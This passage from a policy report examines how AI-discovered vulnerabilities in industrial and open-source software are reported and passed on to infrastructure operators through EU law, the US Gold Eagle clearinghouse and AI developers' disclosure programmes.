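| 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available | A final report on the flaw's severity and impact, the attacker if known, and the fix |

The manufacturer files each report once, on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to ENISA and to the national CERT (which the EU calls a CSIRT) in the country where the manufacturer has its main EU base. That CERT normally passes the report to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale, but in exceptional cases it can delay this for security reasons.

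These teams already work together in the CSIRTs network, whose secretariat ENISA provides. Under NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, each country also names one team to coordinate disclosure, so a researcher can ask for help if a maker doesn't reply. The directive also required ENISA to set up a European vulnerability database, which opened in May 2025. It has separate views for critical flaws, exploited flaws and flaws whose disclosure European teams coordinated. The database gives operators another place to look now that NIST no longer analyses every CVE entry. But it draws heavily on the same public records, so it probably has some of the same gaps.

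The Act also requires manufacturers to tell affected users about an exploited flaw and, where necessary, what they can do about it. This is the most useful part of the Act for operators. If a manufacturer doesn't tell users in time, the national teams may do so themselves. A manufacturer that sells through dealers now has a legal reason to find out where its controllers ended up. CISA's disclosure process doesn't require manufacturers to contact their customers.

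Most AI-found flaws fall outside this duty. The Act counts a flaw as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission. Its preamble excludes flaws found through good-faith testing. If a researcher's model finds the faulty password check and nobody has attacked it, the pump company doesn't have to report it. At VulnCheck's exploitation rate, the duty would apply to about 1.4% of flaws. Manufacturers and researchers may report any other flaw voluntarily.

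If the EU required reports of every flaw, as China does, governments would hold details of far more unfixed flaws, and a leak or break-in would expose them all to attackers. Dozens of security experts raised this concern even about the EU's narrower duty in a 2023 open letter, while the law was still being negotiated. A duty to report every flaw would also flood national teams with AI-found flaws that they have no way to fix.

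The parts of the Act that apply from December 2027 should help more. As adopted in 2024, they require manufacturers to fix flaws without delay and to publish information about them once an update is available, even if no one has exploited them. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a bought-in component must also tell whoever makes or maintains that component. The pump company would therefore have to tell the supplier of the password check, which could then warn its other customers.

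However, these repair duties apply only to products that go on sale from that date or are substantially modified afterwards. The reporting duty also covers older products. If attackers exploit a fifteen-year-old pump controller, its manufacturer has to report the attack, but the Act doesn't require it to write a patch.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws. It would make ENISA's platform a single entry point for incident reports that companies currently file separately under different EU laws. This would reduce operators' paperwork after an attack, but it wouldn't extend manufacturers' reporting duty to flaws that nobody has exploited.

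### Britain and Japan

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, runs a free service called Early Warning. British organisations register their internet addresses and receive alerts about possible attacks and vulnerable systems. Most of the emails in the field experiments failed because the senders didn't know whom to contact, and registration solves that problem for the NCSC. But the service misses equipment behind a firewall, as any outside scan does, and it can't alert organisations that haven't signed up.

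Japan's JPCERT/CC is an independent non-profit that works closely with the government. Researchers send their findings to the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body, and JPCERT/CC then contacts the makers and settles when to disclose. The two organisations publish the advisories together in Japan Vulnerability Notes, a free public database. Researchers therefore know where to report a flaw even when a small maker has no security contact, but a Japanese utility, like an American one, still has to see the advisory and recognise that it covers its own equipment.

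The contact list in the July guide reflects this difference. For Japan, it gives an address for reporting flaws, and for Britain, a service where organisations can report incidents and malicious activity.

The guide doesn't mention AI or explain how either agency would handle AI-found flaws, although it advises makers to set up programmes that can adjust to changes in the "frequency and quality" of reports. In an earlier assessment, published in May 2025, the NCSC noted that attackers were already exploiting flaws within days of disclosure. It predicted that AI would shorten that time further, increasing the danger to poorly secured operational technology.

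The guide also suggests that makers who lack the staff to deal with researchers can let a national team do it for them. A small controller company that has received a hundred AI-generated reports would have good reason to do this. The national team would then have to sort the reports, and CERT/CC already turns away valid reports when it is short of staff.

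## What is the US government's Gold Eagle clearinghouse, and is it working?

The US government launched Gold Eagle in July 2026 to sort AI-generated reports in bulk before they reach analysts such as those at CERT/CC. The clearinghouse doesn't appear to have published any results by early December, so outsiders can't tell how well it works. CISA has explained how reports enter the clearinghouse, but officials have said much less about how warnings would reach operators.

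### What the president ordered

Section 2(d) of President Trump's Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury secretary 30 days from 2 June 2026 to form "an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". AI companies and operators can choose whether to take part. The clearinghouse's first job is to coordinate scanning, so that several organisations don't search the same software for the same flaws. It must also find and validate flaws itself, decide which need fixing first, and coordinate the distribution of patches.

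The mandate mentions patches but not mitigations or notices, which operators also need. Under the order, Gold Eagle could tell a utility to disconnect a controller that will never get a patch, but it is not required to.

The order put the Treasury in charge of forming the clearinghouse. The Treasury had to consult CISA, the National Cyber Director (a presidential adviser) and the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. The White House's launch release lists the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as partners but doesn't mention the NSA. The NSA has a more definite role elsewhere in the order, where its director decides which AI models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models".

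The White House announced Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. The Treasury houses it, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. A day later, SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration hadn't said which agency would oversee daily operations. In August, CISA said it was helping to run the clearinghouse. By September, the law firm Wiley's *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* described the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as joint managers, so a researcher might struggle to work out whom to contact about a missing report.

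The order provided no new money. It is "subject to the availability of appropriations", and the White House says the partners built Gold Eagle with the government's existing resources. Section 2 tells the budget office to look for grant money, but for developers of AI tools that detect flaws. Those tools would give Gold Eagle more reports to process.

### One report through Gold Eagle

Officials have used the name Gold Eagle for two different things. At the launch, it meant a broad effort to find flaws, fix them and tell people about them. In a fact sheet on 14 August, CISA described it more narrowly as "a software capability" that takes in AI-generated reports, validates them and removes duplicates, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

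Suppose an AI developer runs its model on the firmware of several hundred industrial devices. The model finds the faulty password check in the pump controller, along with a thousand other suspected flaws, and the developer sends the whole batch to Gold Eagle. A researcher who found the same flaw by hand would report it directly through VINCE, which CISA wants people to keep using for "traditional vulnerability disclosure". A utility already under attack would still report the attack through the older incident channels.

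Gold Eagle's software would check the batch for flaws that someone else had already submitted, then validate the rest. Officials don't appear to have explained how validation works. A computer can test a flaw in an open-source program by building a copy and running the attack on it. Testing the pump controller may require the device itself or a good simulation, so validation could be much slower for operational technology.

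Paul Ruggiero of the Software Engineering Institute, CERT/CC's parent, told Cybersecurity Dive that automation and AI will rank the reports before CERT/CC gets them for "potential" disclosure, so CERT/CC could still reject the pump report. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) explains that a report that meets CISA's requirements for coordinated disclosure opens a case in VINCE. The case then proceeds like any other. The pump company would hear from an analyst and might never learn that the report had come through Gold Eagle.

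| Step | What officials have said | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating who scans what | The White House said in July that some of this had begun | Announced without details |
| Searching for new flaws | A senior official said in July that Gold Eagle would use models such as Mythos | Promised |
| Taking in reports, removing duplicates, validating | CISA described the software in its fact sheet | Confirmed |
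| Ranking | The White House said in July that it had begun; Ruggiero later described automated ranking as still to come | Partly confirmed |
| Opening a case with the maker | CISA described this in its fact sheet | Confirmed |
| Helping to write the fix | A senior official mentioned a team of industry and government engineers | Announced without details |
| Telling operators | Administrators were still building the system in July | Promised |

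Even for the confirmed steps, the evidence comes from the government's own descriptions. Nobody seems to have published an example of a flaw that went through Gold Eagle from beginning to end.

### How would a utility hear from it?

In July a senior official told reporters that Gold Eagle's administrators were creating a way to share information about flaws with "stakeholders" without leaks, according to The Record. The White House promised defenders in government and industry "prioritized and actionable" information. The law firm Wiley lists faster delivery to operators among Gold Eagle's functions. None of these accounts explains how an operator would sign up, or whether it would be notified before the public advisory.

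*Gold Eagle Initiative*, a note on the launch by the law firm McDonald Hopkins, found that the public couldn't use the system yet and that it was unclear who would be able to. CISA's fact sheet has since made things clearer for people who want to submit reports. For now, a water utility will most likely learn of a Gold Eagle finding when CISA or the product's maker publishes an advisory. The clearinghouse may get that advisory published sooner, but the utility still has to notice it.

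An ISAC could help with this, but the government hasn't given ISACs a defined role, and neither the executive order nor the launch release mentions them. In its July summary for members, WaterISAC listed the participants as federal agencies, open-source software providers and operators. Some ISACs may be involved informally, since their members include large banks and power companies, the operators most likely to have joined Gold Eagle. A small water utility can't spare an engineer for a federal project, so without WaterISAC it probably has nobody at the clearinghouse who knows its equipment.

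Bob Costello, formerly CISA's chief information officer, expects the smallest operators to gain the most from Gold Eagle. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, he argues that sharing what AI finds would "level the playing field" for local governments and others that can't look for flaws themselves. That is a good reason to build Gold Eagle, but the benefit depends on getting the findings to these operators, which is the part officials have described least.

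### The Super Intelligence Force

Operators may soon have another federal body to deal with. On 4 October President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI. Its job includes coordinating the government's "engagement" with infrastructure organisations, AI companies and civil society groups, according to Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. CISA had no visible part in it. A month later, experts told Cybersecurity Dive that the task force could struggle to work with operators if it left CISA out.

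Their worry is reasonable, because a new task force would have to rely on the contacts of CISA's regional staff or spend years building its own. CISA is still a partner in Gold Eagle and may be more involved than the public announcements suggest. But operators have heard conflicting accounts of its role all year. In May, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that CISA had taken a less prominent role in the response to models like Mythos. An industry source told Axios that companies found it harder to know whom to share threat intelligence with. In June, CISA's acting director told Cybersecurity Dive that the agency was ready to take a leading role in carrying out the president's order.

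The responsibilities could soon change again. In late November, Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026) reported that the White House was reorganising its cyber policy and operations after a leadership shake-up. The same week, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) announced a "whole-of-government effort".

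States are also setting up programmes, including one that California announced in August to support the detection of flaws in state systems and critical infrastructure. A Californian water utility could in principle hear about a flaw in its pump controller from the maker, WaterISAC, CISA, Gold Eagle, the task force or the state. But it might not be told at all if each assumed that another had warned it.

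### Too few analysts

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC can't afford enough analysts for a programme of this size. Reports could wait weeks or months for review.

The Software Engineering Institute plans to let software do the first sorting, which should help because software can discard duplicates much faster than people can. But analysts would still have to deal with each maker afterwards, which is often the slow part.

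Even a small share of the AI findings would give CERT/CC many cases. Anthropic reported about 21 open-source flaws a day between May and November. If one in ten of those needed a coordinator, CERT/CC would get about two new cases a day. If each case stayed open for 45 days, it would have about 95 open at once, all from a single AI developer. CERT/CC could keep up by accepting only the most serious cases, but then many finders would be no better off than before Gold Eagle existed.

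The analysts' workload may be lighter than this, because most people who find flaws will probably keep reporting them to makers first. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard thinks they will turn to the clearinghouse only when a flaw "needs national coordination". If so, Gold Eagle would receive only a small fraction of the flaws it hopes to sort.

### Only members coordinate

Low participation would most hurt Gold Eagle's ability to remove duplicate reports. Suppose two people independently find the same flaw and each has a 30% chance of reporting it to Gold Eagle. Gold Eagle would receive both reports, and so have a duplicate to remove, only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). At 70%, it would still catch only about half of the pairs. A few big AI developers could improve these odds quickly by joining, because they find so many flaws.

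Coordinated scanning has the same limit. "Deconfliction only works on the people inside the tent," Moussouris said, and researchers who don't take part will keep scanning whatever they like. Moussouris thinks Gold Eagle could more realistically stop government agencies from duplicating one another's scans. The White House can order those agencies to take part.

Gold Eagle should count duplicate reports before it merges them. If three finders independently submit the flaw in the pump controller, attackers with similar models will probably find it too, so it should move up the queue. Officials haven't said whether Gold Eagle counts duplicates.

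Companies have several reasons to stay out. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, told GovCIO Media & Research that they may hesitate to report a flaw that has no fix to the government, particularly when they don't know what protection they would get. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) reports one lawyer's warning that a bank could face regulators or lawsuits over what it submits. A large collection of unpatched flaws is also an obvious target for thieves.

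The administration's relations with AI developers may also matter. SC Media expected Anthropic to take part, and the government wants to use Anthropic's Mythos model to look for flaws. But in June the government had forced the company to take Mythos offline for several weeks, citing security. A company might be wary of relying on the government's goodwill after that, though this doesn't mean Anthropic will hold anything back.

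### Is the Treasury the right host?

Moussouris also objects to putting the Treasury in charge. Researchers and makers have spent decades learning to trust CERT/CC, and they have working relationships with CISA. The Treasury has "neither the coordination mission nor those relationships". A rationale for the arrangement is that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos.

For reports, the choice of host may matter less than Moussouris fears. If CISA's description is accurate, the pump company will deal with the same CERT/CC analysts as before. The host matters more for notices, because a bank's security chief has every reason to open a message from the Treasury, while the manager of a water plant may never have had one and could easily take it for a scam. If Gold Eagle sends its own notices, it would do better to send them under the name of CISA or the sector's ISAC.

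Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, would rather the government hadn't set up a clearinghouse, because "the private sector is doing a great job here". But he still wants the government to restaff CISA, which Congress made responsible for raising awareness of vulnerabilities, and rebuild the agency's relationships with industry. Noah Ringler, who led AI policy at the Department of Homeland Security, also sees no clear need for a separate body when the resources could have gone to existing ones.

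CISA replies that Gold Eagle will supplement the work of companies and security researchers, not replace it. Jamison reports that CISA's ordinary disclosure programme continues under its established standards. CISA is right about the rules, since nobody has to use Gold Eagle. But reports from both routes go to CERT/CC. If its analysts spend their time on large batches from AI developers and it gets no new money, a researcher with a single report about a pump controller will probably wait longer.

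Companies have launched several coordination projects of their own, including Lorenc's at Chainguard. It is unclear how these will work with Gold Eagle. Lorenc hopes they will cooperate and expects "some flowchart about who you tell in what order".

### What a central clearinghouse could add

Despite these criticisms, Moussouris thinks a clearinghouse could provide "real value if it is executed well". It would have to validate findings before they reach maintainers, remove duplicates and get fixes to everyone affected.

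Gold Eagle would help most with flaws in shared components. Suppose three finders each report a faulty password check to a different maker, one in a pump controller, one in a hospital ventilation system and one in substation equipment. Each maker patches its own product without realising that the fault came from a common supplier. If all three reports went to Gold Eagle, its software could match them, and CERT/CC could contact the supplier and arrange for the advisories to come out on the same day. An ISAC is less likely to make the connection because it sees mainly its own sector. CERT/CC can do this today, but only if the reports reach it and an analyst spots the match.

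The government can also help rank flaws, because it knows more than most makers about what foreign hackers and criminals are trying to attack. It could tell makers which flaws to fix first, then help operators apply the patch, or reduce the risk another way if an industrial system can't be patched. Lorenc calls telling people about a flaw and what to do about it "a really important role for the government".

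Users sometimes write their own patches for old versions of software that its makers have abandoned, and Cybersecurity Dive suggests that Gold Eagle could tell other users about them. This would mostly help with open-source code, because owners of a fifteen-year-old pump controller, for example, rarely have the source code for its firmware and so are unlikely to have written a patch to share.

Moussouris's advice is "don't boil the ocean". Critical infrastructure software and the main open-source packages contain far more flaws than one organisation can handle. Gold Eagle could start with flaws in components that several industries share, where a central body has the clearest advantage, and leave flaws in a single product to its maker until it has more analysts.

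### What the government would have to publish

The government doesn't appear to have released figures on Gold Eagle's processed reports, resulting patches, participating organisations or spending. No audit or congressional testimony about its results seems to be public either. By early December it had been running for nearly five months, long enough to finish three 45-day cases in a row, so there should be some results to report.

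Moussouris urged the Treasury to record a baseline from the start, "or nobody will ever know if this helped", and to share its success stories. Those stories might persuade more companies to join, but they wouldn't show how Gold Eagle does in an average case. The total number of reports processed could also mislead. Of 10,000 reports, for example, 4,000 might be duplicates, 3,000 might not describe real flaws and 2,000 might describe flaws that makers already knew about. Gold Eagle would then have told makers about only 1,000 new flaws, though it might still have saved them a great deal of reading.

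Publishing a breakdown needn't reveal any unpatched flaw. Anthropic publishes one in its ledger, which allowed VulnCheck to criticise Anthropic's fix rate. Gold Eagle could publish similar totals and a few others that matter more for a public body.

| Figure | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Reports received, and the number of organisations that sent them | Whether finders use it |
| Share of reports that were duplicates, invalid or already known to the maker | How much sorting it spares makers |
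| Typical time from submission to contact with the maker, and to an advisory | Whether it is faster than ordinary VINCE cases |
| Valid reports that CERT/CC declined | Whether there are enough analysts |
| Budget and staff, and where they came from | Whether other disclosure work has suffered |
| Flaws that attackers used before Gold Eagle told operators | Whether warnings come too late |
| Operators warned, and the share that patched or took another protective step | Whether it protects anyone |

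The last figure would be the hardest to collect, because someone would have to ask operators about any equipment that outside scans miss.

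## Can AI developers and software companies distribute the findings themselves?

AI developers often know about a flaw before any clearinghouse does, because their staff ran the model that found it. They also have more to spend. The president's order gave Gold Eagle no new money, while OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises $1 billion in subsidised model access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services. So far the developers have mainly used these advantages to get software fixed and to give operators access to their models. They don't appear to run a regular service that warns operators about flaws in products the operators own.

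### Project Glasswing's members

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, it named eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the Mythos model. Of the eleven, only JPMorgan Chase works mainly outside technology, and none mainly makes industrial control equipment.

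Eight weeks later, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the project's expansion to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic acknowledged that the first group had not represented power, water, healthcare and communications well. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA also received access.

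Anthropic chooses organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most members, it estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a mid-sized water utility would affect far fewer, though an attack on a company that supplies thousands of utilities might affect that many. Many of the new members are software makers. This way of choosing is defensible because one patch from a maker can protect all its customers, provided they hear about it and install it.

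But Anthropic didn't name the new members of Project Glasswing or their countries, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*, so a utility that wants to know whether anyone is searching its controllers for flaws has to ask the manufacturer.

In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the top tier of its Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved security teams its most capable models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic and the US government jointly review new applicants for that tier.

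### Makers hear first

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report a flaw to the maker before anyone else. They differ on when the public finds out.

| Developer | When it normally publishes | What an operator can learn earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | After 90 days or when a patch is out. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, the limit falls to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for others | Nothing, unless the maker passes it on |
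| OpenAI | When the maker agrees, with exceptions but no fixed deadline | Nothing, unless the maker or a body such as CISA passes it on |
| Google's Project Zero | After 90 days, or 30 days after a patch that meets that deadline | The product's name and the deadline, under a trial that began in July 2025 |

The new deadlines in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* could leave coordinators little time. If a maker doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic plans to take the finding to an outside coordinator but still publish on the original date. For a critical flaw, the coordinator would have about 15 days left, compared with the 45 that CERT/CC typically allows. A maker working on a fix can ask for another 14 days, and Anthropic may give more for an exceptionally complex repair, an exception that controller companies will probably need often.

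Anthropic aims for seven days when attackers are already using a flaw. After any patch is released, it generally waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details, to give users time to install the patch. By the Moody's figures, fewer than half of organisations would have installed it by then. Anthropic may wait longer if a patch is unusually hard to deploy, and that exception should cover most industrial equipment.

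Anthropic has also missed its own deadlines. Nearly three weeks after the public ledger opened, VulnCheck counted ten findings that Anthropic had still not revealed after the 90-day limit.

Some of Anthropic's findings affect industrial equipment through shared code. Its dashboard lists a high-severity flaw in open62541, an open-source implementation of OPC UA, a standard that industrial machines use to exchange data. Anthropic reports such flaws to the project's maintainers. Any controller company that uses the code then has to add the fix to its firmware, and its customers have to install the update. Anthropic's policy doesn't make anyone responsible for telling those customers. Anthropic searches closed-source products only with authorisation, so its staff wouldn't look for flaws in the invented pump controller unless someone entitled to authorise the search, presumably the maker, had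 done so.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) is more accommodating to makers. OpenAI keeps reports private by default and usually publishes only with the maker's consent. It may publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, or if the maker can't be reached or won't act, and it may also inform CERTs and CISA. A controller company that needs a year to test a patch might prefer this to a 30-day limit, but its customers wouldn't know when they would hear about the flaw. OpenAI's disclosure team also checks whether OpenAI uses the affected product and alerts the right staff if it does. This is sensible, but it gives OpenAI an early warning that the product's other users don't get.

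OpenAI sends reports to open-source projects and also pays for help. Its *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme in which engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits check findings before maintainers see them. In the first week, the engineers found hundreds of bugs and sent 64 proposed code changes and 51 problem reports to 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026).

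Google's Project Zero, which searches for flaws in both Google's and other companies' products, has long kept to a strict 90-day disclosure deadline. According to Tech Brew, Google and Microsoft quarrelled in 2015 when this rule led Google to publish a flaw. In a trial that began in 2025, the team waits about a week after reporting a flaw, then announces the product's name and the date the deadline expires. The trial included flaws found by Google's AI system Big Sleep. A utility could see that a fix was due for a product it owned, but it wouldn't know what to disconnect in the meantime.

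### What Glasswing partners may tell others

Glasswing partners also find flaws, but Anthropic's deadlines cover only those that Anthropic discovers. At first, confidentiality terms limited what partners could tell outsiders. In May, Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic loosened the terms that week. It told the Wall Street Journal that partners had originally asked for the confidentiality terms, and that it had adapted them as the programme matured.

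Partners may now share their findings with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers and the press, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. An ISAC is an industry body, so a partner that finds a flaw in water equipment can report it to WaterISAC, but it doesn't have to. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in its own product has an obvious reason to keep quiet until the patch is ready.

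### Akrites, Lightwell and Athena

Dozens of companies have also joined projects that fix open-source flaws before the public hears about them. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, announced one such project, Akrites, on 25 June. Its 19 founding members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, two large banks and the phone company Vodafone, but no power or water utility.

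A shared response team at Akrites takes in findings, removes duplicates, validates the rest and helps to write fixes. Its director, Perron (2026), told the oss-security mailing list that the team will normally have a patch ready before it discloses anything, and will try to involve maintainers early in writing it. If a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites will publish the fix itself. Wheeler (2026), who works at the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, pointed out that this rule covers only packages that nobody maintains, contrary to a rumour on the same list that Akrites would apply it to any project that was too slow.

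Like Bachmeyer, longtime Linux kernel developer Jonathan Corbet doubts that AI-found flaws can be kept secret and worries that trying to will slow the fixes. In an open letter, Akrites' founders cite the risk of leaks, and they want one confidential channel in place of many, according to The Drop Times' *Akrites Sets Coordinated Model for Open Source Vulnerability Response*.

Akrites has promised to help critical infrastructure install patches. Pat Opet, JPMorgan Chase's security chief, wants to judge it by the patches that users deploy, not those it publishes. This is the right measure for operators, but the Linux Foundation's announcement doesn't explain how Akrites will reach them.

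IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat are selling a different service, Lightwell. They announced it in May with a $5 billion investment and more than 20,000 engineers, according to SecurityWeek's *IBM and Red Hat Commit $5 Billion to Secure Open Source*. Subscribers to Lightwell Network can install more than 6,500 repaired open-source packages. Lightwell adds security fixes to the old versions customers already run, so they don't have to upgrade and retest everything that depends on the package.

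A second offering, Lightwell Clearinghouse Premier, lets members submit a flaw and request a fix under embargo. Red Hat has opened it only to qualifying financial firms and plans to add government, healthcare and telecommunications, but doesn't mention water or power.

Lightwell gets fixes to some operators directly, but it suits a bank that assembles its own software better than a water utility, which can't replace one package inside a sealed controller. The company that makes the controller would be the more useful customer. Palo Alto Networks plans to combine Lightwell's fixes with "virtual patching", which blocks an attack on the network while the flaw stays in the product. That could help a plant that can't stop its pumps to install a fix, if it has the right security equipment protecting them.

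Dan Lorenc's firm, Chainguard, launched Athena on 16 June as a coalition whose members pool their findings and fix them under embargo. Help Net Security's *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches* quotes Lorenc as saying that Athena had processed more than 20,000 findings and patched 500 projects, and that its first coordinated disclosures were about a month away. Three weeks later, Chainguard (2026) reported more than 40,000 findings, 42% of them of critical or high severity. These totals don't show how many patches operators have installed.

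Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainguard, JPMorgan, BNY Team Up to Secure Open Source from AI Threats* lists Alex Stamos's firm, Corridor, among Athena's founders, so Stamos has an interest in preferring private projects to Gold Eagle.

| Project | What goes in | What comes out | Who runs it | Which operators it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akrites | Findings in critical open-source software | Fixes for maintainers, then coordinated disclosure | The Linux Foundation, with a shared response team | Member banks and phone companies; others have only a promise of help |
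| Lightwell | Flaws that IBM, Red Hat or members find | Repaired packages, with fixes also offered to the original projects | IBM and Red Hat | Paying customers; only financial firms for embargoed fixes |
| Athena | Findings that members pool | Patches, mitigations and coordinated disclosure | Chainguard leads the coalition | Member banks; others through the repaired software |

The memberships overlap a great deal. JPMorgan Chase belongs to Glasswing, Akrites, Athena and the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure. Chainguard, IBM and Red Hat all joined Akrites while running projects of their own. The overlap may help the groups avoid sending a maintainer duplicate patches for the same bug. It also gives JPMorgan, the largest bank, several chances to hear about a flaw early, while a water utility has none.

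### Giving the operator a model instead

AI developers can let operators search their own systems instead of sending them findings. This works best for organisations that own their code. Users of Claude Security, a scanning product built on one of Anthropic's public models, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, according to CyberScoop. That is more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. The counts may cover bugs of different severity, but a company that finds a flaw in its own code doesn't have to persuade anyone else to fix it.

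The hypothetical pump company would benefit in the same way. Its customers own much less code. A mid-sized utility might have two people in IT, one control engineer and a contractor who visits when something breaks. If it gets a good notice about the pump controller, the engineer would have to check the equipment list, perhaps phone the contractor, and block the connection. That might take an afternoon, plus a visit to install the patch at the next planned shutdown.

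A utility that uses a model has to find the flaw first. It can have a public model review its firewall rules or sort security alerts without special permission. Claude may refuse to help it confirm that an attack works unless the utility has joined the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* recommends the lowest tier, Defense Access, for most infrastructure operators. The utility would have to verify its identity, describe its security work and use multi-factor authentication. From 15 December 2026, it will also need phishing-resistant authentication, such as a hardware key, and will have to stop using long-lived passwords for its software connections. Anthropic aims to answer applications within two days.

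The paperwork is manageable, and the computing may be cheap. Anthropic originally set Mythos's price, after free credits, at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written (a token is a word or part of one). At those rates, a scan that read 10 million tokens and wrote one million would cost $375.

Checking the results would cost much more. If the scan produced 150 possible flaws and each took an hour to check, one employee would need about four weeks. The utility could correct its own settings, but it would have to report flaws in the controller to the maker and wait for a fix. If 500 utilities each scanned the same controller instead of receiving a single notice about a flaw, they would all repeat this work, and the maker might receive 500 reports of the same flaw.

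A model can, however, find problems that no notice will cover, such as a remote connection that a contractor opened years ago and forgot. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, model access and technical help. It reports that teams checked code and settings, developed patches and confirmed the fixes without interrupting the water supply. OpenAI does not say how many utilities were involved or how many flaws the teams found, so this shows that the approach can work at a water plant but not how often it does.

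Small utilities would probably do better if somebody else ran the model. Credits help only with money, and Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) notes that infrastructure organisations have long lacked staff and time as well. Anthropic can approve security firms to use Claude for customers, who receive a finished report without using the model themselves. OpenAI's partners offer more than 35 products and services that use its models, and its pilot with MS-ISAC includes training and hands-on help.

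### Who decides who gets help first?

An AI developer can act on a finding within hours and knows exactly how the attack works, but it usually doesn't know who owns the affected product. A software company such as Microsoft has an advantage because it can send the patch and the notice through the same update system, though a company that sells controllers through dealers can't do this.

Private companies also choose whom to protect first. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), by June organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos, while OpenAI was vetting organisations for its own restricted models. A large bank can afford to lobby for access, but a rural water district probably hasn't heard of the programme.

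Anthropic replies that it can't yet release such models to everyone safely, and that it chooses who gets access by how much harm an attack could cause. It wants eventually to extend access to hundreds of thousands of defenders, and suggested at Glasswing's launch that an independent body with public and private members might be best placed to run the work in the long term. Publishing the requirements for each tier has made the choice less arbitrary. But Anthropic also weighs an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. It may therefore turn down a foreign grid company for reasons unrelated to how badly the company needs protection.

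OpenAI says it is starting with defenders who have heavy responsibilities and few resources. By September it had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces, though these included security companies and police forces as well as operators. It also said that the utilities at its second meeting together serve more than half the US population. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that this figure is based on attendance and doesn't show whether the utilities have fixed anything.

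The companies' commercial interests affect what they give. At launch, Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for its own model and $4 million in donations to open-source groups. In August it added a $35 million fund, also in credits, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Credits help people who are ready to use a model and bring in future customers, but they can't pay for a maintainer to take a month off from a day job to write patches. OpenAI expects defenders to use up its $1 billion within about six months, by early March 2027, and utilities that come to rely on the service may then have to pay.

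Lightwell began with banks, which can afford it. Red Hat says it has to add sectors one at a time because each needs its own legal and disclosure arrangements. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why water and power are missing from the sectors Red Hat has named for later.

The developers could help operators without choosing among them. Anthropic already tries to include a suggested patch with each report. It could add a draft notice for operators that states which versions are affected and what to disconnect, and let the maker correct it. The maker, CISA and the relevant ISACs could then all send the same text on the day of publication.

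## Who should be warned before a patch exists?

If every channel waits until publication day, attackers learn of the flaw when operators do. Early notices give some operators a head start, but each notice adds to the risk of a leak, which would harm everyone who wasn't warned.

### How the risk of a leak grows

Suppose a coordinator warns n organisations, and each has the same small probability p of leaking the flaw, regardless of what the others do. The chance that they all keep the secret is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1%, the risk of a leak is 14% when 150 organisations are warned and 99% when 5,000 are.

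Nobody has a good estimate of the chance that a recipient will leak, and it rises with the length of the embargo. If each recipient has a 0.01% chance of leaking on any given day, and a hundred recipients know for ten days, the chance of a leak is about 10%. If they hear only the day before publication, it is about 1%.

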